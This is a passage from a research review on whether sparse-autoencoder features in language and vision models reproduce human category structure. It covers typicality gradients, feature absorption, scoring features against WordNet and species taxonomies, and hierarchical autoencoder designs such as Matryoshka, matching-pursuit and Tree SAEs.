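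To estimate typicality, the team multiplied each of an object's values by the corresponding average for its category and added up the products. The result is close to Rosch and Mervis's family resemblance score, and would equal that score divided by the number of category members if every value were 0 or 1. Across nine categories, the median correlation between these estimates and human typicality was 0.55.

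| Category | Correlation with typicality |
|---|---|
| Weapon | 0.69 |
| Vehicle | 0.67 |
| Clothing | 0.66 |
| Vegetable | 0.62 |
| Fruit | 0.55 |
| Furniture | 0.43 |
| Body part | 0.42 |
| Tool | 0.34 |
| Animal | −0.14 |

The last four were not statistically significant. Rosch had left animal out of her own ratings because the word is ambiguous.

Vectors learned from text matched human typicality about as well as vectors trained on human judgements. One set of text vectors with 300 dimensions had a median correlation of 0.52, and a sparse set with 2,500 dimensions had 0.56. A 50-dimensional version of the sparse set had only −0.25, so training on human judgements made it possible to match typicality with far fewer dimensions. It also clearly improved the prediction of similarity. For 48 objects from different categories, the correlation with people's similarity judgements was 0.90 for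 the 49 dimensions learned from human judgements and at most 0.39 for the text vectors.

Differences in how typicality was measured may therefore explain part of the gap between 0.55 and the near-zero results for SAEs. Zheng and colleagues compared members with their category's average, used the strength of each dimension, and kept only categories with at least 25 objects. Bolik and colleagues compared members with the category's name and ignored strength. A useful next step would be to calculate family resemblance from SAE features, by counting how many other birds activate each feature that fires on "robin".

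### Could the gradient run backwards?

None of this shows how a single "bird" feature treats robins and penguins. Findings from earlier sections suggest an odd possibility, that it could favour the worse examples. This is an inference, not something any of these studies reports. It has three premises:

1. Common concepts are more likely than rare ones to have their own features.
2. A member's own feature can absorb the general content and silence the parent.
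3. Typical members of a category tend to be the common ones.

If all three hold, a "bird" feature could fire on cassowaries but not on robins, because robins have a feature of their own and cassowaries don't.

The first premise has good support from Templeton and colleagues' counts. The evidence for the second comes mainly from spelling, where *C²R* found at most slightly more absorption for common letters. The third looks weakest, because Roberts and colleagues found no correlation between an item's typicality and its frequency in BERT's training data. But they used an ordinary correlation, which a few very common words can dominate, and their word counts probably include other meanings, such as orange the colour. Barsalou's frequency effect is also a reason for doubt, because it concerns only how often people encounter something as a member of the category. Absorption probably depends on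 how often the item appears in the SAE's training data in any role, so an atypical bird like the chicken could count as frequent because it appears constantly in recipes.

If typicality and frequency are unrelated, absorption would flatten the typicality gradient instead of reversing it, because the parent feature would fail to activate on common members whether or not they were good examples.

The weak results for feature sets are inconclusive. In the example above, silencing one bird feature on "robin" would lower the word's overlap with "bird" only from 0.22 to 0.21. Absorption can't explain the weak typicality correlations that Shani and colleagues found, because they didn't use SAEs.

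A direct test would need birds that separate typicality from frequency:

| Bird | Typical | Common in text | If firing follows typicality | If absorption follows frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | yes | yes | fires | silent |
| Wren | yes | no | fires | fires |
| Chicken | no | yes | weak or silent | silent |
| Cassowary | no | no | weak or silent | fires |

Comparing the feature's activations for robin and cassowary can distinguish the two explanations, because they make opposite predictions for that pair. Both predict stronger activation for wren than for chicken.

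Researchers should also analyse activation strength separately for birds with and without their own features. Among birds without one, the "bird" feature might still fire more strongly on better examples, and averaging over all birds could hide this. Where the "bird" feature doesn't fire, they would have to check that the specific feature carries the bird content, as Chanin and colleagues did with "short". They could also compare dictionaries of different sizes. As dictionaries grow, the "bird" feature should stop firing on robins and chickens first, then on wrens, and eventually on cassowaries.

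## Do feature hierarchies match WordNet and the tree of species?

Typicality ratings exist for only a few dozen categories, and lists of basic-level categories cover only a few hundred. Researchers who want to score many features at once therefore use a reference taxonomy, which is a written hierarchy of categories. WordNet and the biologists' tree of species cover thousands of categories, and a program can look up whether one category lies under another. A high score shows that the features agree with the taxonomy, but it is evidence that they resemble human categories only to the extent that the taxonomy matches how people think.

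### Scoring a feature against WordNet

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, scored features by the ImageNet classes they fire on. The 1,000 classes are WordNet categories, many of them very specific, such as Pembroke corgi. In WordNet, a more general category is called a hypernym. For each feature, the team found the lowest common hypernym, which is the narrowest category that contains every class the feature fires on. They then calculated two scores:

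height = average number of links from those classes up to the lowest common hypernym

ontological coverage = classes the feature fires on ÷ all ImageNet classes under the lowest common hypernym

Height measures how general the category is, and ontological coverage measures how much of it the feature fills. (The coverage score in the nesting test is different, because it compares two features.)

Suppose a feature fires on Pembroke and Cardigan corgis, the only two corgi classes in ImageNet. Their lowest common hypernym is "corgi", one link up, so the height is 1 and the ontological coverage is 2 ÷ 2 = 1. If the feature also fires on toy poodles, the lowest common hypernym becomes "dog", two links above all three classes. ImageNet has 118 dog classes, so ontological coverage drops to 3 ÷ 118, or about 0.03. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that one extra class can lower the score this sharply.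 They also note that a feature that fires on a single class always has an ontological coverage of 1, so the score is informative only for features that fire on several classes.

### Whales and woodwinds

The team trained an SAE with 12,288 features on each of DINOv2's 40 layers. Each SAE's input was the class token, a list of numbers in which the model gathers information about the whole image.

In the early layers, the class token contained almost no information about the image. At layer 24, most features fired either on one class or on many unrelated ones. One exception fired on seven kinds of bird. Its ontological coverage, the share of the category's classes it fired on, was 0.119, which implies that ImageNet has 59 bird classes. Layer 36 had 90 features that each fired on every class in a multi-class WordNet category and no others, including features for whales, woodwind instruments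 and elasmobranchs (sharks and rays). The paper's discussion section states that early layers align better, but its results show that later layers do.

Ninety features are 0.7% of the dictionary, although the paper doesn't report how many of the others ever fired. Some matched categories are also tiny. ImageNet has only two whale classes, grey whale and killer whale, so a feature gets a perfect score if it fires on both and on nothing else. Even so, a feature would be unlikely to match a two-class category by chance. The 1,000 classes form 499,500 pairs, so even if 100 of those pairs were complete WordNet categories, a random pair would have only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being one of them.

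Visual resemblance is a more plausible alternative explanation. Grey whales and killer whales look somewhat alike, and both usually appear at the surface of the sea in photographs. In the paper's examples, heat maps of the image regions that mattered to the whale feature highlighted the animals, which is evidence against scenery as the explanation but not against resemblance. Olson and colleagues didn't compare their scores with those from shuffled class labels, an untrained network, or groups of classes that look alike but belong to different categories.

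### Five ranks of living things

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* used the tree of species in iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things, to set the group sizes of a Matryoshka SAE, in which smaller dictionaries lie inside larger ones. The groups had 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536 features, which the paper gives as the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the tree.

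For each feature, the team took the 16 images that activated it most, found the lowest common ancestor of every pair, and averaged the depths of those ancestors. A kingdom has a depth of 1 and a family has a depth of 5. The team also scored how similar each feature's images were to one another, giving more weight to images that activated the feature strongly.

| Group size | Rank that the size comes from (depth) | Average depth of common ancestors | Average similarity of images |
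|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | kingdom (1) | 3.33 | 0.06 |
| 16 | phylum (2) | 2.92 | 0.08 |
| 69 | class (3) | 3.85 | 0.09 |
| 359 | order (4) | 3.86 | 0.16 |
| 1,536 | family (5) | 4.06 | 0.24 |

The sizes span five ranks, but the average depth rises by less than one and falls between the first two groups. We should expect a kingdom feature to average more than 1, because two animals often share a phylum too, but 3.33 lies between class and order. The first group has only three features, so one odd feature could shift its average a lot. Image similarity, by contrast, rises at every step and quadruples overall. Larger groups seem to contain more specialized features, but the specialization follows the tree of species only loosely.

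The average can also suggest a rank that the feature doesn't fit. Suppose half of a feature's 16 images come from one family of birds and half from a family in a different order, with no two from the same genus. The 56 pairs within a family have a depth of 5, and the 64 pairs across families have a depth of 3, because the lowest rank they share is the class of birds. The average is 3.93, close to the depth of 4 for an order, although the images come from two orders.

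Taking the group sizes from the taxonomy builds part of the result into the method. An SAE with three features has to use broad ones, so depth would probably rise somewhat with any set of increasing sizes. The largest size may not depend on the taxonomy. The team gave the dictionary twice as many features as an embedding has numbers, so embeddings of 768 numbers give 1,536 features however many families there are. The study reports no depths for other group sizes, for an ordinary dictionary, or for shuffled species labels. A useful comparison would rank the features of an ordinary SAE by how often they fire and cut the list into groups of the same five sizes.

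### What a language model's own vectors look like

When features match a taxonomy badly, the cause could be the SAE or the network. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied the network directly. A language model has a vector for each token in its vocabulary, and the better a token's vector lines up with the model's final activations, the more likely that token is to come next. They first whitened these vectors, transforming them so that they vary equally in all directions.

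Park and colleagues then looked for one vector for each WordNet category. Adding the "animal" vector to the activations should make animal words more likely without changing the odds of a mammal word against a bird word. For that to hold, every animal word must have the same dot product with the "animal" vector, and other words should have a dot product of zero. A perfect "bird" vector would therefore show no typicality gradient, because "penguin" and "robin" would have the same dot product with it. Park and colleagues expect some scatter in practice but didn't test whether it follows typicality.

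They prove that if such vectors exist, the difference between a child's vector and its parent's is at right angles to the parent's. For example:

- animal = (3, 0, 0)
- mammal = (3, 2, 0)
- bird = (3, 0, 2)

Subtracting the "animal" vector from the "mammal" vector gives (0, 2, 0), which is perpendicular to the "animal" vector. The "mammal" vector is therefore the "animal" vector plus a separate part that distinguishes mammals. The corgi example used to explain absorption was built the same way, with p for dogs and p + c for corgis.

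The main tests used Gemma 2B, a small Google model that predates Gemma 2 2B, and 593 noun and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words each. The team estimated each noun category's vector from 70% of its words. The dot products between this vector and the vectors of the other 30% were about as predicted, while those for random words were near zero. When the team shuffled the word vectors, the dot products for the held-out words were also near zero.

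The team also added the direction from "plant" to "animal" to the activations. This raised the scores of animal words relative to plant words by 5.1 on average, and changed the scores of reptile words relative to mammal words by only −0.06. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the change at the final layer depends only on the dot products between the added direction and the word vectors, and the team had fitted the category vectors to make those dot products similar within each category.

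### Right angles from nonsense

The prediction about right angles needs careful controls. For real parents and children, the cosine between the parent's vector and the child's vector minus the parent's was close to zero. When Park and colleagues replaced the parent with a random category, the cosine was far from zero. But subtracting an unrelated vector from the child's guarantees a negative cosine (−0.71 if the two are perpendicular and equally long). This control shows that a child's vector contains its own parent's vector, not just any category's.

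However, a child's vector can contain its parent's simply because the child's words are among the parent's words. Suppose "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly" have perpendicular vectors of length 1 and form a made-up category. The category's vector is their average, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). A subcategory that contains only "toaster" has the vector (1, 0, 0). The difference between the subcategory's vector and its parent's is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓), which is perpendicular to the parent's vector even though the categories are meaningless.

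Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues base their objection on cases like this in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. Whitening pushes word vectors towards right angles with each other, and could make them exactly perpendicular if a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens. The prediction would then hold for any hierarchy, even an invented one. Gemma 2B has about 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so the argument holds only approximately. But Golechha and colleagues found similar patterns for random groups of words and for untrained word vectors. They also found that words for joy lay near zero on an axis for sadness, although we might expect opposites to have negative values.

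Park and colleagues partly answer this objection. When they included all the words, their shuffled vectors also gave cosines near zero, as the objection predicts. They then drew a separate random 70% of the words for each category, so that a child's words were no longer all among its parent's. The real vectors still gave cosines near zero, but the shuffled ones moved to about −0.2. This is a large difference, because cosines between random directions in 2,048 dimensions are typically about 0.02. Shuffling also removed the similarity between siblings such as "mammal" and "bird". The 70% test and the sibling similarities are therefore better evidence that the network encodes WordNet's hierarchy than the right angles, which are poor evidence on their own.

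Even so, the model may not need any special mechanism for hierarchy. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, built vectors from a simple rule about how often words appear near each other. In their fit, the association between two words falls to about 29% of its previous value with each additional WordNet link between them. The resulting vectors gave nearly the same right angles as Gemma's.

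The rule also predicts that the directions along which words vary most will separate broad branches before narrow ones. In a small taxonomy of organisms, the first direction hardly distinguishes the branches, the second separates animals from plants, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Nava and Wyart tested this on many 15-word trees from WordNet, using word vectors from word2vec and Gemma. Both sets of vectors matched the prediction much better than shuffled words did. However, they used only trees in which every category splits in two and left out words with more than one sense in their word list, so they tested the parts of WordNet where a tidy hierarchy is easiest to find.

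### What this means for an SAE

Park and colleagues note that the vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" are closely aligned, which could make them hard for an SAE to separate. They suggest describing the network with "animal", "mammal minus animal" and "bird minus animal" instead, since the differences are perpendicular to the parent. In the corgi example, the faithful SAE did this, but the absorbing SAE's "corgi" feature points along p + c, the same direction as the category vector for corgis. A match between a decoder direction and a category vector therefore can't rule out absorption.

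Park and colleagues' whitening method also works only at the final layer, whereas most SAE features come from earlier layers. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes this limit and adds that the method covers only concepts with single-token names. It examines intermediate layers and multi-token names as well, such as Babe Ruth in the category of baseball players.

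### Is the reference taxonomy human?

WordNet's levels aren't the levels that psychologists measure, even though people wrote it. "Dog" is two links above Pembroke corgi. "Bird" is four links above the American robin, with thrush, oscine and passerine in between, and few people use the last two. Dog and bird are both basic-level categories for most city dwellers, yet a feature for birds could have twice the height of a feature for dogs.

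Distances in WordNet also depend on researchers' decisions. A WordNet category can have several parents, so Nava and Wyart had to choose one for each category to get a tree. They chose the parents that made the tree deepest, then removed categories without a suitable word and joined the remaining links. Their distances therefore differ from WordNet's own.

The tree of species is even further from everyday categories. Biologists group species by descent, although *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* calls the taxonomy human-defined. "Tree", "fish" and "bird" turned out to be basic categories for Rosch's students, but only "bird" corresponds to a single group, a class. Sharks and bony fish belong to different classes, and the smallest group that contains both is a phylum that also includes birds and mammals. No group corresponds to "tree", because trees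 include oaks, pines and many other plants that aren't closely related. Judged by this taxonomy, a feature that fired on exactly the things people call trees would look like a vague feature for plants. Olson and colleagues' feature for elasmobranchs gets a perfect score, although most people have no everyday word for that group.

Finding a tree also doesn't show that a network has categories at several levels. Standard clustering methods can produce a tree from any data, even random points, and so can the procedure that O'Neill and colleagues used to find feature families. If the items are animals, the tree will partly match biology, because related species tend to look alike and writers tend to mention them in similar contexts.

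Different null comparisons would rule out different explanations for a match:

| Null comparison | What a better match than the null would rule out | Studies that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels or word vectors | the scoring method produces the match by itself | Park and colleagues; Nava and Wyart |
| Untrained vectors or network | the match doesn't depend on training | Golechha and colleagues, for word vectors |
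| Equally large clusters of ordinary activations | the SAE adds nothing to similarities already in the network | none of these |
| Another taxonomy of the same items | any sensible grouping would match as well | none of these |

Comparing features with two taxonomies tests most directly whether they group things as people do, and the most useful items are those the two taxonomies classify differently. Oaks are more closely related to roses than to pines, but people call oaks and pines trees. A feature that fires on oaks and roses but not pines matches botany, and one that fires on oaks and pines but not roses matches everyday use. In photographs, a feature could group oaks with pines just because they look alike, so researchers would also need to test look-alikes that people don't call trees, such as tall cacti.

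## Can an autoencoder be built to keep general and specific categories together?

Standard training discourages an SAE from firing both "dog" and "corgi" on the same input, because the sparsity penalty is higher for two active features than for one. Several teams have changed the loss or the architecture so that the two can fire together, either by encouraging a hierarchy of features or by building one in.

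### Nested dictionaries and nested sparsity

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* changes the loss. The features of a Matryoshka SAE have a fixed order. Training requires a good copy of the input from the first few features alone, then from a longer list that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary:

loss = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖², summed over the dictionary sizes m

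Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features. The earliest features contribute to every term, so the loss is lowest when they represent things that occur often. Later features can add detail.

The corgi example shows why this discourages absorption. The network represents a corgi as p + c, where p stands for dogs in general and c for what distinguishes corgis. Suppose the inner dictionary contains only "dog" and the full one adds "corgi". If "dog" fires on a corgi, the inner dictionary rebuilds p and leaves a squared error of 1. If "corgi" absorbs the dog content and "dog" doesn't fire, the inner dictionary rebuilds nothing and the error is 2. Absorption still reduces the sparsity penalty by 0.59λ, but if the loss counts that penalty only once, absorption lowers the total loss only when λ is above 1.7.

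The team trained a Matryoshka SAE with 65,536 features on Gemma 2 2B, with four inner dictionaries of 2,048 to 30,720 features. At an L0 of 40, its absorption rate on first letters was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE, and it needed one feature per letter instead of three. However, it explained slightly less of the variation in the activations (70% against 72%), and training took about 50% longer.

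The team also studied a small model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 features, a feature for female words did not activate on "Lily" or "Sue", which had features of their own. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had a feature for each name and a general feature for female names that activated on both.

The team acknowledges that its evidence on absorption comes mainly from first-letter tasks and one language model. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the nested loss doesn't guarantee that the same useful features will recur in another training run or at another sparsity level.

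Nested dictionaries may also cause hedging, in which a general feature takes on some of the content of specific ones, because the inner dictionary is small. Suppose all dogs share a direction p, and each dog belongs to one of three equally common breeds with distinguishing directions c₁, c₂ and c₃ at right angles to each other. The best single "dog" direction is then p + (c₁ + c₂ + c₃)/3. To rebuild a dog of the first breed exactly, the breed's feature must add ⅔c₁ − ⅓c₂ − ⅓c₃, which cancels the content of the other two breeds. Any two breed features then have a cosine of −0.5, although the breeds' own directions have a cosine of 0.

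This may explain a result that Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) report in *From Flat to Hierarchical*. They trained SAEs on artificial data with 20 known concepts: 11 parents and nine children, with the children divided equally among three of the parents. The Matryoshka SAE avoided absorption, but its features for sibling concepts pointed away from one another more than the true concepts did.

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek nest the sets of active features instead of the dictionary. In the version that Grandien and colleagues tested, the SAE reconstructs each input eight times, first from its 64 strongest features, then from its 128 strongest, and so on up to all 6,144. The loss is a weighted sum of the eight errors, with a weight of 8 for the sparsest reconstruction and 1 for the fullest. A "dog" feature too weak to be among the top 64 can still improve the later reconstructions, so training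 is less likely to stop it from activating.

### A small autoencoder under each feature

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build the hierarchy into the architecture. Each feature of a top-level SAE has a small SAE of its own, which runs only when that feature is active:

x̂ = Σ (zⱼdⱼ + detailⱼ), summed over the active top-level features j

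The first part is the usual activation zⱼ times a decoder direction dⱼ. The second comes from the small SAE, which receives only a few numbers computed from the input and keeps only its strongest feature. For a corgi, "dog" could contribute p and its small SAE c. The loss also includes a tenth of the error left by the top-level features alone, so that they have to be meaningful without their children.

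The team trained this hierarchical SAE on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B, using Wikipedia articles in many languages. The SAE reconstructed the activations better than an ordinary TopK SAE with the same number of top-level features, and needed little extra computation. Its absorption rate also rose more slowly as the dictionary grew. To test whether it was more consistent across languages, the team translated 1,000 English passages and compared the eight strongest features at the end of each version. Two lists of eight can differ by at most 16 features. The English and French lists differed by 8.4 on average, compared with 9.8 for the ordinary SAE, and the differences were also smaller for the other five language pairs.

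Muchane and colleagues conclude from examples that the SAE learns hierarchical meanings. One top-level feature responds to question words and has children for "what", "where" and "who", which are kinds of question word. But a "marriage" feature has a child for divorce and a "Bay Area" feature has one for Stanford, and these children are not kinds of their parents.

The architecture also rules out some patterns found in human categories. Each child feature has only one parent, so bagels would need one feature under bread and another under breakfast. A parent can have only one active child at a time, so an input about a corgi and a poodle can activate only one of the two breed features under "dog".

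### Matching pursuit

Costa and colleagues change how the SAE chooses its features. A standard encoder scores all the features at once, but theirs uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm that chooses them one at a time:

1. Start with the whole input as the remainder.
2. Find the feature whose direction best matches the remainder.
3. Add that feature's contribution to the reconstruction and subtract it from the remainder.
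4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

After each step, the remainder is at right angles to the direction just chosen, so the next feature has to capture something new, as "corgi" does after "dog" has captured the general content.

On the artificial data, this was the only design that recovered the separation between parents and children and the similarities among siblings, though it also did worse when siblings were very similar. It reconstructed the activations of four image models more accurately than the other SAEs with the same number of active features. Costa and colleagues present it as a tool for finding one type of structure, not as a better SAE in general.

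Matching pursuit doesn't prevent absorption once a dictionary contains an absorbing feature. In the corgi example, say the dictionary has a "dog" feature with direction p and a "corgi" feature with direction (p + c)/√2. For a corgi, "dog" scores 1 and "corgi" scores 1.41, so the algorithm picks "corgi" first. That leaves no residual, so "dog" never fires.

Results from a real network, GPT-2 Small, fit this. Cao and colleagues found that the matching pursuit SAE had the most accurate reconstructions but did considerably worse than an ordinary TopK SAE on absorption and splitting.

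### Learned trees

Cao and colleagues' own design, Tree SAE, arranges features in layers and assigns each feature at most one parent, from an earlier layer. If the parent is inactive, the SAE sets the child's activation to zero. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors after the first layer, after the first two, and so on, much as in a Matryoshka SAE.

The SAE learns the tree during training. A feature assigned to the wrong parent may never fire, so the algorithm regularly reassigns such features. It adds up the loss on the inputs where each parent fires, divides that total equally among the parent's children, and places each new child where its share would be largest. Suppose the total loss is 8 for parent A and 3 for parent B, and there are four children to place. The first two go to A, where their shares are 8 and then 4. The third goes to B, where its share is 3, and the fourth goes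 to A, where its share is 2.7.

Tree SAEs with about 24,000 features had absorption rates close to those of Matryoshka SAEs on GPT-2 Small. They also had more parent–child pairs that passed Cao and colleagues' combined test of coverage and decoder directions. Children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, as expected of distinct subcategories. But the design leaves many features dead, and some pairs in the tree still fail the decoder-direction part of the test.

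According to Grandien and colleagues, the feature forest method of Luo and colleagues (2026) trains several SAEs and learns how their features are related, using constraints on the structure and deliberately perturbing the features.

### Seven requirements for a hierarchy

Each team tested its own design in its own way. Grandien and colleagues compared six designs on the same terms, using requirements that they drew partly from research on taxonomies:

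1. Each feature should stand for something a person can understand.
2. A child should be more specific than its parent.
3. Children of the same parent should resemble one another.
4. When a child is active, its parent should be too.
5. The parent should usually be at least as active as the child.
6. When a parent is active, at least one of its children usually should be as well.
7. When a parent's children are more active, the parent should be too.

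The measure for the fourth requirement, activation implication, is the coverage score from the nesting test, P(parent active | child active).

The measure for the seventh, conditional correlation, takes all inputs on which at least one child is active:

conditional correlation = rank correlation of a_parent(x) with the largest a_child(x)

Here a(x) is a feature's activation on input x. Suppose "corgi" has activations of 1, 2 and 3 on three pictures, and "dog" has activations of 3, 2 and 1. Activation implication is 1, because "dog" fires on every picture where "corgi" does. But conditional correlation is −1, because the activation of "dog" falls as that of "corgi" rises. Grandien and colleagues call this pattern soft absorption.

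They measured how specific a feature is by how similar the images that activate it are, using the image model itself to compute similarity. They checked this measure on the human-made hierarchy of ImageNet classes, where it ranked the child class as more specific than its parent in 94% of pairs.

The six designs were TopK, nested dictionaries, nested sparsity, the hierarchical SAE, matching pursuit, and a design by Li and Ren that divides features into groups and penalizes activity in some groups more than in others. The team trained them on representations of captioned web images from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model that takes both images and text. Each SAE had about 6,144 features, and the team counted only the 64 strongest on each input.

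Only the hierarchical SAE comes with a tree. For the others, the team linked two features as parent and child if the parent was active for at least 90% of the child's activity, weighted by the strength of the child's activation. They then removed very small families, features with very many children, and redundant links. High activation implication in these graphs therefore results from how the team built them.

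### How deep the hierarchies go

The table gives averages over three training runs. Depth 1 is the top level, so features at depth 3 have both a parent and a grandparent.

| Design | Features in the hierarchy (CLIP) | Depth 3 or more (CLIP) | Depth 3 or more (DINOv2) | Depth 3 or more (Gemma 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 80 | 102 | 28 |
| Separate groups | 974 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
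| Nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,147 | 315 | 588 |
| Hierarchical SAE | 6,137 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the hierarchies have only two levels, so they can't represent animal, dog and corgi as three separate levels. The hierarchical SAE is limited to two because its architecture has 361 parents with 16 children each. An ordinary TopK SAE forms hierarchies surprisingly well without being designed to. About a third of its features belong to families, and Grandien and colleagues found that the children were generally more specific than their parents and similar to one another. But the parents often fired without any of their children.

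Nested sparsity is the only design that regularly produces deeper hierarchies, although some of that depth may come from near-duplicate features. On CLIP, about 1,700 of its features, mostly at the lower levels, overlapped with their closest sibling on more than half of the images that activated either one. Features at the second level were clearly more specific than those at the first, but further levels added little. A third level that repeats the second with small variations doesn't narrow the category the way going from dog to corgi does.

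### Claims that the comparison challenges

Findings conflict most sharply on the hierarchical SAE. Muchane and colleagues report that hierarchical meanings clearly emerge, but Grandien and colleagues found that the images that activated a feature were about as varied as random ones, and that parent features were nearly always more specific than their children. For example, one parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to either.

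Muchane and colleagues used text and up to about 16,000 top-level features, whereas Grandien and colleagues used images and 361. Their evidence also differs, because Muchane and colleagues showed examples in which the child was strongly active, while Grandien and colleagues averaged over the whole tree. The best families in such an SAE may therefore make sense even if the typical family does not. Until someone computes the same averages for the text version, its examples are weak evidence that most of its children are subcategories.

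The comparison supports the claim that nested dictionaries have less absorption, but not the claim that their later features specialize. Most features in its graph were general, and child features were about as likely to be less specific than their parents as more specific. The dictionary was less than a tenth the size of the one tested on Gemma 2 2B, which may have left little room for specific features. But in the Matryoshka SAE whose group sizes came from the tree of species, specialization also followed that tree only loosely.

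Matching pursuit again gave the most accurate reconstructions, leaving 6% of the variation in CLIP's activations unexplained, compared with 11% for TopK. But although it had recovered a small artificial tree, it produced no hierarchy on CLIP or DINOv2, and at most one family on Gemma 4. Grandien and colleagues suggest that choosing features one at a time keeps similar features from firing together. They did get a graph for CLIP by linking features with another method, but parents fired on only 12% of their children's inputs, and the child was more specific in only 3% of pairs.

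### Why parents weaken

All five designs that produced families on CLIP showed soft absorption. Their average conditional correlations were positive, but each had many families in which the parent weakened as its children grew stronger. Matryoshka designs reduced the problem of silent parents but did not reduce soft absorption.

A penalty on activation strength would favour soft absorption, because even partial absorption lowers it. The more a picture looks like a corgi, the more of the dog content the "corgi" feature can represent, and the more weakly the "dog" feature activates.

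That can't be the whole explanation, because most of the SAEs in the comparison limit the number of active features instead of penalizing their strength. Under such a limit, weakening "dog" doesn't make room for another feature, because "dog" still counts as active. The image model might also contribute. If its activation vectors all have about the same magnitude, a picture with more corgi content has less of everything else, including dog content. Even a perfect SAE would then show the parent feature weakening as the child feature strengthens. The comparison doesn't separate these possibilities.

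Grandien and colleagues suggest that reducing both forms of absorption may require rethinking the sparsity limits, and that a less sparse SAE with consistent families could be more useful than a sparser one without them.

### Angels, eggs and billiards

Two feature families in the nested-sparsity SAE on CLIP differ from human categories. In the first, a "birds" feature has children for many types of bird, but also one for angels. Angels have wings and feathers and can fly, so they share more of the usual bird attributes than penguins do, yet people don't count them as birds. The second family, which is part of the first, has a "chicken" feature with children for roosters, hens and eggs. Roosters and hens are kinds of chicken, but eggs are only associated with chickens.

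Grandien and colleagues accept such links because they define a hierarchy to include specific aspects of a thing as well as kinds of it, so a tennis racket can be a child of tennis. Their scores therefore don't measure class inclusion, and a perfect score wouldn't show that the features form a taxonomy in the psychologists' sense.

In the second family, a "pool" feature has children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables. Swimming pools and billiards tables look quite different, but captions use the word "pool" for both, and CLIP learned to match pictures to captions. An image model trained without captions would have no such reason to group them. People who know both meanings of the word don't treat billiards as a kind of swimming pool.

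Other families made less sense. One parent, automatically labelled "asheville", fired mainly on birds in flight, and its children included features for plants and the moon. Another, labelled "moroccan", had children that fired on placeholder graphics.

### What an imposed tree can show

In a Tree SAE or a hierarchical SAE, a child feature can fire only when its parent does, so finding that pattern is not evidence about the network. Accurate reconstruction is better evidence, because it shows that a tree can describe the network's activations well. But it doesn't show that the network uses that tree, or even that it's the only tree that fits.

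The network in the earlier example has three independent colours and three shapes. A hierarchical SAE with three colour parents, each with a child for every shape, can rebuild a blue square exactly from "blue" and the "square" child below it. An SAE with three shape parents and colour children can also do this with the same number of active features. Both trees fit perfectly, but each imposes an order on colour and shape that the network doesn't have.

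To show that a network uses a parent category, researchers would have to change the parent's content in the activations and check how this affects the network's output. For example, removing the "dog" direction might change the network's answers about both corgis and poodles but leave it able to tell the two breeds apart. That would be evidence, which reconstruction scores cannot provide, that the network uses the "dog" category.

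## Why might people and networks arrive at similar hierarchies?

A network could learn a "dog" category without anyone building a hierarchy into it, because the things it learns about already fall into groups. Dogs share more attributes with one another than with cats, and more with cats than with buses. Learning these groups helps any learner that has to predict many attributes from limited experience. On this shared-statistics account, people and networks arrive at similar hierarchies because they compress information about a similar world. Rosch and colleagues applied part of this idea to people when they wrote that human categories are "not arbitrary but highly determined".

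### Eight plants and animals

*Précis of Semantic Cognition* (Rogers and McClelland, 2008) summarizes a theory of this kind from their 2004 book. Their main example is a small network that receives an item and a relation, such as "canary" and "can", and must activate the correct attributes ("grow", "move", "fly" and "sing"). Each of its eight items has its own input unit, so at first a robin is no more like a canary than like a rose.

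After 50 rounds of training, the network's internal patterns for all eight items were still nearly the same. After 100 rounds, plants and animals had separated, but the oak was closer to the rose than to the pine. After 150 rounds, trees had separated from flowers too. Rogers and McClelland attribute this order to the way attributes vary together. When the network learns that canaries can move, the same change to its weights improves its predictions for robins and salmon. But the change it makes in learning that canaries sing worsens its predictions for salmon, and later examples undo it.

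However, the items and attributes came from Collins and Quillian's tree, so the hierarchy was already in the training data. The example shows that a network can recover a hierarchy from lists of attributes, but not that attributes in the world form one. In *Extending the Rogers and McClelland Model of Semantic Cognition*, Jain, Lake and Gureckis describe the model's features as a well-known limitation and extend the model to learn from raw pixels. The best evidence for a hierarchy in real text is Nava and Wyart's finding that two words are less associated the more WordNet links separate them.

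### Strongest patterns first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli worked out the mathematics for a simpler network in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*. Each object again has its own input unit. A hidden layer turns the input into a list of numbers, and an output layer turns that list into predicted attributes. The network is linear, meaning each unit only adds up its weighted inputs.

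Suppose we put the objects and attributes in a table, with a 1 wherever an object has an attribute. A singular value decomposition breaks this table into modes:

table = Σ s u vᵀ, summed over the modes

Each mode pairs a pattern over objects, v, with a pattern over attributes, u. In one mode, v might be positive for animals and negative for vehicles, while u is positive for "breathes" and negative for "has wheels". The singular value s is the mode's strength. If the weights start small and change slowly, the network learns each mode in a time of about

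t = (τ/s) × ln(s/ε)

Here τ sets the unit of time, and ε is both the mode's starting strength and how close the mode must get to its final strength to count as learned. Stronger modes take less time to learn.

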